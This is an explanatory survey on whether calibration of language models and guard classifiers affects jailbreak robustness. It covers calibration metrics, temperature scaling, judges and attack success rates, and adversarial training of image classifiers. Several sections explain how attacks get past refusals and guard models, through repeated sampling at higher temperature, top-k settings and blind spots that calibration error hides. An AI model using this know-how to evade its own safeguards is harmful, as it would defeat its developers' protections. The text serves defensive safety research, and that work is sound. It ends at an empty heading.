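# Does better uncertainty calibration make models harder or easier to jailbreak?

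## What calibration and jailbreaking mean

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its predictions matches how often they are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A jailbreak is a prompt or other manipulation that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. There are plausible arguments that better calibration makes a model harder to jailbreak and others that it makes a model easier to jailbreak, and it may also make no difference.

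One argument is that a model can resist manipulative prompts by declining to answer whenever its confidence is low, since these prompts tend to look unusual and unusual inputs should lower its confidence. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, trace this idea to Chow's 1970 proposal that classifiers withhold a prediction when they are uncertain. They tested it on models from the Llama 2 family. In the models fine-tuned on human feedback, withholding uncertain responses removed between 70% and 99% of the unsafe ones.

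The opposite argument is that calibration makes models easier to jailbreak because it makes them less confident in their refusals. An attacker has to lower the probability of refusal further if it starts at 99% than if it starts at 60%. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy, so calibrating them usually lowers their confidence.

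Both arguments leave out what the model is confident about. It may be confident that a picture has a certain label, that an answer is true, that a request is harmful or that it will refuse. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier is perfectly calibrated, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues defined it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), when for every confidence level p, a share p of the predictions at that level is right. No finite test can check this at every p. In practice researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

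ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins b, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right, and another 100 at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The ECE doesn't show that all of the error comes from the most confident predictions. It also doesn't show the direction of the error, because underconfidence (confidence lower than accuracy) raises it as much as overconfidence does. Finally, the ECE is an average over the inputs the tester collected, while an attacker looks for the worst input.

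Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A newer 110-layer network classified the photographs more accurately but had an ECE of 16.53%.

### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, which in the example is 130 out of 200, or 65%. If the model had given 0.7 wherever it gave 0.9, the ECE would have been zero and the accuracy would still have been 65%.

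Discrimination is separate from calibration. It is how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, regardless of the numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance is 0.5. In the example, the AUROC is about 0.55, and it stays there after the correction from 0.9 to 0.7 because the order of the predictions has not changed. If the model gave 0.65 to all 200 predictions, the ECE would again be zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.50 because confidence would no longer distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

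Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated much the same case in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers to each. A predictor that always returned the overall average had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another returned 0 or 1 at random, with the odds set by the question's difficulty. It had the worst calibration of the four predictors they tested, with an ECE of 0.33, but its AUROC was 0.67.

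Tomani and colleagues scored their uncertainty measures by AUROC, which depends only on how responses are ranked, because they judged it better than calibration measures for free-form answers. A system that withholds its most uncertain responses only needs to rank them well, so it can work even if every confidence value is wrong. Their result therefore supports the claim that uncertainty can flag unsafe output, but it doesn't test whether calibration helps.

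### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into the study of calibration. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by one number T, the temperature, and only then turns the results into probabilities:

probability of label k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

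The sum in the denominator runs over all labels j. With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the leading label gets a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which raises their entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose T so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible on examples held out of training. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, adjusting this one number reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

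Dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't change which label has the largest logit, so predictions and accuracy stay the same. Every doctored image that the classifier mislabeled before temperature scaling gets the same wrong label afterwards. Calibration can therefore go from poor to good without changing which inputs fool the model, which is a problem for both of the opening arguments. A system that also blocks low-confidence predictions might behave differently after scaling, but with two labels the order of inputs by confidence doesn't change either, so moving the blocking threshold would have had the same effect.

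Language models also have a sampling setting called temperature, which does affect what they write. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. Dividing the logits by T before each draw can change which tokens are drawn, so it can turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

### Token confidence and stated confidence

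A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely label. For a language model, confidence can mean at least two things. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is.

Stated confidence and token confidence can differ a good deal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. The gap can also depend on language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence on multiple-choice questions in African languages had an ECE of 0.561, against 0.429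 for token confidence, while in English the two were about equal.

Comparisons of this kind depend on how the experimenter measures token probabilities, and Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They used all 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. Each model answered every question and stated its confidence. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on the answer fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. In one condition that text was the bare question, and in another it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a probability.

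The same answers had an average token confidence of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. Token confidence was on average too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. With the bare question, the ECE of stated confidence and that of token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the full prompt changed this difference by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Under either metric, the switch reversed which confidence score looked better in 8 of the 20 combinations.

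The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so the new context must have changed that ranking as well as the scale of the confidence values. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. In a third condition, Kim and Kang only moved the word "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply, and this made little difference.

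Stated confidence also had weaknesses. When Kim and Kang asked the model to rate its confidence in an answer they supplied, it rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one. Swapping one accepted form of a correct answer for another could change the rating by 0.114.

The questions were short, factual and in English. The models were open, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with checks on models of up to 72 billion. Kim and Kang did not test any attacks. But a jailbreak usually changes the text before a response, and if an ordinary change of instruction can move average confidence from 0.15 to 0.73, calibration measured on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of calibration on an attacker's prompts.

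### Attacks, refusals and the systems that check them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add that the alteration happens once the model is in use, which separates it from tampering with the training data. Adversarial training means generating such examples against a model and training the model on them. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within set limits.

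Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack through the prompt that gets around restrictions on a model's output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also count changes to the system's settings, such as its standing instructions or the way it samples tokens. The wider definition is more useful for a question about confidence, since sampling settings act directly on the model's probabilities. Under either definition, a jailbreak is less strictly defined than an adversarial image. The image has a true label, and the experimenter limits how far the attacker may change it. A jailbreak prompt can have any length and wording, and somebody has to decide whether the response was harmful.

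A judge, usually another model and sometimes a person or a list of keywords, decides afterwards whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. It can depend more on the judge than on the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that put harmful requests into less common languages, using 50 requests on each of three open models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model graded whether the responses gave specific and convincing help. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses reviewed only translated the request back into English.

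The number of tries also affects the attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they are valid measures of comparable quantities. Anyone who reports that a better calibrated model had a lower attack success rate therefore has to show that they used the same judge and number of tries for both models.

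A model may decline a request because the request is harmful, which is a safety refusal, or because it does not know the answer, which is an abstention. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy on this distinction between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. Others use "abstention" for both. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) applies the word to malicious requests as well as gaps in knowledge, and Tomani and colleagues apply it to wrong, unanswerable and unsafe cases. In their experiments, however, no single measure worked for all three. Uncertainty in the token probabilities identified wrong and unsafe answers, while a count of hedging words such as "perhaps" worked for unanswerable questions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a model that abstains well also refuses well.

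A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Many guard models are language models. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain how to get a probability from one. They take the logits of the two tokens that stand for the labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", ignore all other tokens, and convert the pair into probabilities that add up to 1. A guard model works while the system is running, but the same classifier can also serve as a judge, which works on the record afterwards. Tomani and colleagues, for instance, used the guard model Llama Guard as one of their judges.

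### Four probabilities

Calibration applies to any probability that someone can later check against an outcome. Four of them come up in research on attacks.

| Probability that | Source of the probability | Outcome that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| a label is right | the classifier's score for its leading label | the true label |
| an answer is right | the language model's token or stated confidence | the answer key |
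| a request is harmful | the guard model's score for "unsafe" | a human label under a safety policy |
| the model will refuse | the language model's forecast of its own response | the response it then gives |

Even if a language model's confidence in its medical facts is perfectly calibrated, that doesn't determine how a guard model will score a request for help forging a prescription, or how likely the language model is to refuse it. A jailbreak also changes the outcome being predicted, whereas doctoring a photograph to fool a classifier changes the prediction but not the true label. A forecast of refusal that was right for the plain request is therefore wrong for the disguised one.

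*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) measured the refusal probability by itself. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in several wordings, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B was very good at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from those it would answer. Its d′, a measure of discrimination that is zero for guessing, was 3.29, compared with 2.40 for GPT-5.2. But Llama predicted refusal far too often. Only 80.0% of its predictions were correct and its ECE was 0.216, compared with 88.9% and 0.095 for GPT-5.2.

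Researchers often use studies of one of these probabilities as evidence about another. Gondil presents the refusal results as an extension of earlier work on the calibration of neural network classifiers and of language models' answers. Liu and colleagues relate their work on guard models to earlier work on calibration in classifiers and in question answering. The method transfers, since the ECE formula is the same whatever the event, but the findings don't transfer so easily. The fact that temperature scaling calibrates a network on photographs is no reason to think that a guard model's 0.9 means 90%, and even less reason to think that a language model will keep refusing when someone rewords the request.

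## Why good calibration on average does not decide what happens under attack

The argument that calibration protects against jailbreaks is easiest to follow for a guard model, whose output is a single probability that a request is harmful. It goes like this:

1. The guard is calibrated, so about 90% of the requests that score 0.9 are harmful.
2. The score of any single request is therefore close to the true probability that this request is harmful.
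3. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request, so it gets a high score.
4. The system blocks requests with high scores, so it blocks the jailbreak prompt.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Suppose half of the requests that score 0.5 are certainly harmful and the other half are certainly harmless. The guard is perfectly calibrated on this group but wrong by 0.5 on every request. Statisticians call the loss from such mixed groups the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet its confidence differs from the true probability on every input. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same analysis to language models, whose calibration error can be zero because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low.

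Step 3 fails because calibration holds only relative to a distribution of inputs. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a disease-risk predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with an unusual medical history. These patients are so few that they barely affect the overall error. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) reports similarly uneven errors in an image classifier. Among CIFAR-100 photographs whose largest logit lay between 10 and 11, the classifier was overconfident by 18 percentage points on the half whose second-largest logit was closer to the largest, and by only 4 points on the other half.

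An attacker needs only one harmful request that scores below the blocking threshold, and good calibration on average over ordinary requests doesn't limit how low that score can be. Gopalan and Hu also describe a stronger property, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many chosen groups. Multicalibration could expose a guard that fails on a known type of jailbreak if that type was one of the groups, but it wouldn't do so for a type that nobody has thought of yet.

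### A guard that gives every request the same score

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that gives every request a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated. No rewording can change the score, so the guard is also stable under attack. But it is useless, because any threshold blocks either all requests or none.

If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares this forecaster with a slightly miscalibrated one, who nearly always forecasts 0% or 100% correctly but occasionally gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. In that comparison, the second forecaster is more useful to anyone who has to act on the forecasts.

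An uninformative predictor can even have a lower measured calibration error than one that knows the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which the expected calibration error (ECE) of a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the forecasts accumulate, while a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event has an ECE of at least 1/3. A developer who compared guards by ECE alone could choose the one that is worse at recognizing attacks.

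### A hundred attacks among a million requests

Now take a guard that works well on ordinary traffic but has a blind spot. It screens a million requests, 100 of them jailbreak attempts, and gives each attempt a score of 0.01. Each of these scores is wrong by 0.99, but together they add at most this much to the ECE:

(100 / 1,000,000) × 0.99 ≈ 0.0001

An ECE of 0.0200 would rise to 0.0201 at most, yet every attack would pass any threshold above 0.01. The attacks might not raise the ECE at all. If 9,900 harmless requests also score 0.01, exactly 1% of the requests with that score are harmful, so the guard is perfectly calibrated at that score.

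The guard stays calibrated only until attackers exploit the blind spot. If they send 10,000 more prompts of the same kind, 10,100 of the 20,000 requests that score 0.01 are harmful, which is just over half. The change in traffic alone has made the guard miscalibrated.

Calibration helps an operator set a threshold for ordinary traffic. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella, and the same reasoning applies to a guard. If letting a harmful request through is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block every request that scores 0.05 or more. With a calibrated guard, no other rule based on the score alone has a lower expected loss. But the rule is only optimal for traffic on which the guard is calibrated, and it lets through every attack that scores 0.01.

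### Recalibration that keeps requests in the same order

Temperature scaling keeps yes/no scores in the same order, and so does any other correction that is a strictly increasing function of the old score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), which deals with threat scores in cybersecurity, proves that each threshold on the old scores then has an equivalent on the new ones. A guard that uses the equivalent threshold blocks exactly the same requests as before, so the same attacks get through.

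For example, suppose a guard blocks requests that score above 0.9. Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75, so the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.75 to block the same requests. If the threshold stays at 0.9, the guard blocks only requests that used to score above about 0.988, and some attacks that it used to stop will pass. If the threshold was 0.1 and stays there, the guard blocks more requests than before, because it now blocks everything that used to score above about 0.012.

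In a before-and-after test with a fixed threshold, calibration could therefore appear to weaken or strengthen the guard, depending on the threshold. Moving the threshold on the original scores would have had the same effect, on harmless requests as well as on attacks.

With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four labels. Image A starts with a confidence of 0.450 and image B with 0.400, but at a temperature of 0.3, A has 0.594 and B has 0.771. B overtakes A because none of B's other labels was close to its top label, while A's second label was at 0.400. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), such reordering can slightly improve how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Any gain against attacks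 would then come from this better separation, which a developer can also improve without calibrating the scores.

### When the model samples its output

Flattening the probabilities does change behavior when a language model samples its output from them. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a harmful request, and the logit for refusal is 4 higher than the logit for compliance. At temperature T, the chance of compliance on one try is p = 1 / (1 + exp(4/T)), and the chance of at least one compliance in 20 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

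| Temperature | Compliance on one try | At least one compliance in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 92% |

Calibration can make a model easier to jailbreak, but only if it flattens the probabilities and the model then samples from the flattened ones. A developer can avoid this by sampling from the original logits and using the scaled ones only to report confidence.

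The fitted temperature also depends on the data used to choose it. On factual questions where the model is overconfident, the best fit is a temperature above 1. On harmful requests the right response is always refusal, and if the model already favors refusal on all of them, the fit keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero. Calibrating on those requests would make refusals more reliable.

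The table describes a model with two possible outcomes. A real response takes many draws, and it can also be partly compliant or make no sense. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label differed between seeds for 7.8% of requests on average, partly because of hardware effects and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, it differed for 19.4%. Refusals became less stable, as expected from the calculation, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because responses at high temperature are less coherent and don't really engage with the request.

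Experiments with jailbreak attacks also give mixed results. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the attack success rate on most models. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 20% over the same range, while another's showed no clear trend.

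Other sampling settings can matter as much as temperature. Under top-p sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. In the two-response example, refusal has a probability of 98.2% at T = 1, so the software discards compliance and the model never complies. At T = 2, the probability of refusal is only 88.1%, so the software keeps compliance as an option, and the chance of at least one compliant response in 20 tries is 92% again. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, however unlikely they are. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found Llama 3.1 8B considerably easier to jailbreak with top-k than with top-p.

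The calculation also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If that chance is 1.8% per try, about 30% of requests succeed within 20 tries. But the average would also be 1.8% if 1.8% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, and then only 1.8% would succeed however many tries were made. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how the chance varies between requests before predicting success over many tries. In its tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

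Repeated sampling can defeat a model that appears to refuse reliably. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 and used a language model to judge the answers. With one answer per request, the judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

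### Calibration that has to hold under perturbation

Calibration is usually averaged over ordinary inputs, so some researchers require it to hold on altered inputs too. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues define the certified calibration error as the largest ECE an attacker can cause by altering each input within a set radius. They demonstrated such an attack by altering ImageNet photographs to lower the probability a classifier gave the correct label without changing the label it chose. The classifier's ECE rose from 3.70% to 47.23%, while its accuracy stayed the same.

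Emde and colleagues calculate the certified error for classifiers that already have two guarantees. Within the radius, the predicted label can't change and the confidence stays between known bounds. They then search for the confidence values within those bounds that give the largest ECE. Because the method assumes that the labels are already robust, it gives no reason to think that calibration makes them robust.

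Greater robustness can even come with worse calibration. Among the models that Emde and colleagues trained, those with more provably correct predictions had better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large ones. They suggest that a wide gap between the first and second label helps guarantee a prediction over a large radius but encourages overconfidence, though they did not test this explanation. *CalCErt* (2026), which derives similar bounds for medical images, also warns that robust accuracy does not imply robust calibration.

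Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to connect robustness and uncertainty directly. They give each input x a score:

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ × H(x)

The sensitivity S(x) is the average difference between the model's output probabilities on x and on slightly altered versions with the same meaning, such as paraphrases. H(x) is the entropy of the output on x, and λ is a positive weight. A positive score means that small changes in wording affect the output more than the model's uncertainty would suggest. Their main theorem uses the score to limit the worst risk over all allowed alterations:

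worst-case risk(x) ≤ risk(x) + L × SUA(x) + κ(x)

Here L limits how much the expected loss can change when the output probabilities change, and κ is a correction for ambiguous inputs. The theorem assumes that such an L exists, that higher entropy means higher expected loss, and that the model follows the most likely reading of an ambiguous input.

The proof is wrong. It replaces the largest difference between outputs with the average difference, which can be smaller, and reverses an inequality when it introduces the entropy term. A simple example contradicts the theorem. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct label and the model always gives both labels a probability of 0.5. Its sensitivity is 0, its entropy is about 0.69, its risk is 0.5 on every input, and κ is 0. With L and λ both equal to 1, the theorem implies that the worst-case risk is at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but risk can't be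 negative.

A weaker bound, which does not involve uncertainty, does hold for ordinary classification error. If no allowed alteration changes the output probabilities much, none changes the risk much either. Hiremath and Hiremath also calculate risk from the model's own probabilities rather than from the true answers. By this measure, a model that complies with a harmful request with 99% confidence has a risk of only 0.01, so even a correct version of the theorem would not limit how often jailbreaks succeed.

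According to a second theorem in the paper, high sensitivity combined with low entropy forces the ECE above a certain level. This can't be true in general, because two models that give the same outputs on the test inputs have the same ECE, however differently they respond to altered versions of those inputs.

The experiments are more informative than the theorems. Hiremath and Hiremath trained a model to give consistent outputs on altered inputs and penalized positive SUA scores. They compared this training with other methods on question answering, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on sorting texts by topic. The results for question answering were:

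| Method | Accuracy on altered questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.8% | 0.142 |
| Temperature scaling | 61.8% | 0.071 |
| Adversarial training | 69.8% | 0.157 |
| SUA training | 73.1% | 0.058 |

Temperature scaling halved the ECE but did not make the model more robust. Adversarial training did, though it slightly raised the ECE. SUA training improved both robustness and ECE, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. However, Hiremath and Hiremath do not name the model or the datasets, and they did not test jailbreaks. The SUA score could also miss a jailbreak that gets confident compliance and still works after small changes in wording, because sensitivity and entropy would both be low.

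Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, however small, some prompt can bring that behavior out. They assume that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, that the ill-behaved part has a weight α above zero and behaves badly after any prompt, and that the two parts differ by at least a fixed amount β per sentence. The prompt length guaranteed to be enough grows only with log(1/α)/β, so reducing α from 1% to 0.01% adds less than one sentence at the β values of 5 to 20 that they estimated for Llama models.

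## How adversarial training changes the confidence of image classifiers

Most experiments that measure robustness and calibration together use image classifiers. A slightly altered image keeps its true label, so researchers can measure accuracy, confidence and robust accuracy on the same images. Adversarial training, the standard way to make a classifier robust, usually lowers the classifier's confidence, but studies disagree on whether it improves calibration.

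### Training on the worst version of each image

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ; w), y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε

Here f is the network, w its weights, x an image, y its true label and δ the alteration. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. The worst version of an image is therefore the one for which the network gives the true label the lowest probability. Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with a gradient-based search called projected gradient descent (PGD).

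*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as dividing all possible images into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries. Random noise has to be strong to push an image across a boundary. But almost any image is very close to a boundary in some direction, and an adversarial example lies just beyond that boundary.

On a boundary between two labels, both labels have the same probability, so confidence is at most 50%. If a network is 99% confident about a photograph a tiny step from a boundary, its probabilities must change steeply over that step. Adversarial training penalizes such steep changes because confident errors on altered images have a high loss. With two labels, the loss is 4.6 if the network is 99% confident in the wrong label, and 0.9 if it is 60% confident. Training can reduce the loss by moving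 the boundary away from the photograph or, where it can't, by making the probabilities change more gradually near the boundary.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) analyzes a case with two images, A and B, that have different labels but are so similar that an attacker can turn either into the other. Suppose A makes up 60% of the data. An ordinary classifier can label both images correctly with full confidence, but its robust accuracy is zero. Under adversarial training, the best fit gives A's label a probability of 0.6 on both images. This classifier is 60% confident and 60% accurate, and no attack changes its answer. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated. Adversarial training lowered confidence and accuracy by the same amount, so lower confidence alone is not evidence of better calibration.

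### Seventy-one robust classifiers and their ordinary counterparts

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of confidence in robust and ordinary classifiers. It paired each of 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture. Of the pairs, 49 classified CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories), 17 classified CIFAR-100 and 5 classified ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). The study recorded the models' confidence on clean images and on images altered with PGD or with Squares, an attack that makes random changes and needs only the model's output.

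On CIFAR-10, the ordinary models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and on PGD images they were more confident when wrong. The robust models were less confident overall, and their confidence still helped distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones under attack. For one widely used architecture, the ordinary version's confidence had an AUROC of 0.93 on clean images and 0.28 on PGD images, which is far worse than guessing. In one adversarially trained version, the AUROC was 0.88 on clean images and 0.96 on PGD images.

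Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 figure can't be an ECE in the usual sense. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so it can't exceed the error rate. The paper's appendix puts the ordinary CIFAR-10 models' average accuracy at about 92%, which limits their ECE to about 0.08. Underconfidence could make it larger, but these models were highly confident. The reported value also barely changes under PGD, rising only to 0.68, although the ordinary models then misclassify nearly every image.

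The paper defines a whole family of calibration errors:

ECE_p = ( average of |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|^p )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the usual ECE. As p grows, the value approaches the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level, even if very few predictions have that confidence. A large p could therefore give 0.67 for an accurate model. The paper doesn't report the p or the bins it used, so its figures can't be compared with ECEs from other studies. The finding that robust models are less confident when they are wrong doesn't depend on these figures.

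Grabinski and colleagues claim that adversarially trained, or robust, models are consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones, but warn that they are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. On CIFAR-100 images altered with PGD, the robust models had a slightly higher mean calibration error (0.23 against 0.22), though the researchers consider the metric unreliable when accuracy is this low. Under the Squares attack, confidence was almost as useful for detecting attacked images in ordinary models as in robust ones. The researchers suspect that robust models are overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in their training.

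The pairs also differ in more than adversarial training. Many of the robust models, but none of the ordinary ones, learned from additional or synthetic images. Robust models with a different activation function, or a different method of shrinking the image between layers, separated right from wrong predictions better than comparable robust models without these changes.

### The opposite result on newer architectures

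Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including accuracy, robustness and calibration. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. The averages were:

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
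| Accuracy on clean images | 0.82 | 0.74 | p < 0.05 |
| Accuracy under attack, as a share of clean accuracy | 0.12 | 0.52 | p < 0.05 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | p < 0.2 |

The calibration errors look tiny because Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error is an average over all labels, including the hundreds that have almost no probability on a given image, so it is very small. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and an adaptive error of 0.0006 have a geometric mean of about 0.0055.

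The increase from 0.0056 to 0.0068 is about a fifth, but the evidence for it is weak. If adversarial training had no effect, a difference at least this large could occur in as many as one in five comparisons. Across all 326 models, the rank correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error was 0.07, which is not statistically significant. Hesse and colleagues state that adversarial training impairs calibration in a broad and diverse set of models, but their data fit the absence of a consistent effect about as well.

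They also tried to reproduce the earlier result with similar models. On three ImageNet networks from the ResNet family, the average ECE was 0.27 for the ordinary versions and 0.09 for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because the earlier study used too narrow a set of models. Only two of their own 11 pairs are ResNets, while six are ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional design, and three are transformers.

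A likely reason the architecture matters is that some newer models are well calibrated before adversarial training. Suppose adversarial training lowers accuracy from 82% to 74%, as in the table, and lowers average confidence by 15 percentage points. A model that started at 90% confidence would go from overconfident by 8 points to overconfident by 1, so its calibration would improve. A model that started at 83% would go from overconfident by 1 point to underconfident by 6, so its calibration would worsen. The results for one transformer, ViT-B/16, fit this explanation. Its calibration error was 0.0034 with ordinary training, well below the average, and 0.0072 with adversarial training. But this measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it can't confirm that the adversarially trained version was underconfident.

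The choice of metric may also contribute to the reversal, since the reproduction used the plain ECE and the main comparison didn't. The ordinary networks' ECE of 0.27 is also puzzling, because the ordinary versions of these three architectures misclassify only 23% of ImageNet images on average in the appendix by Grabinski and colleagues. Overconfidence alone could not raise their average ECE above 0.23, so some of the calibration error must be underconfidence, unless the versions in the reproduction were less accurate.

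Another result in *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that most of it is. Five ordinary ResNets, including a ResNet18 and a ResNet50, had an average ECE of only 0.04. The reproduction also used a ResNet18 and a ResNet50. If they were the same two networks, its third network, a wide ResNet, must have had an ECE above 0.6 to bring the average to 0.27. A network that classifies about 80% of images correctly must be severely underconfident to have an ECE that high. The apparent benefit of adversarial training would then come mostly from one severely underconfident ordinary network, and would not show that adversarial training corrects overconfidence.

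### Easily attacked images and poor calibration

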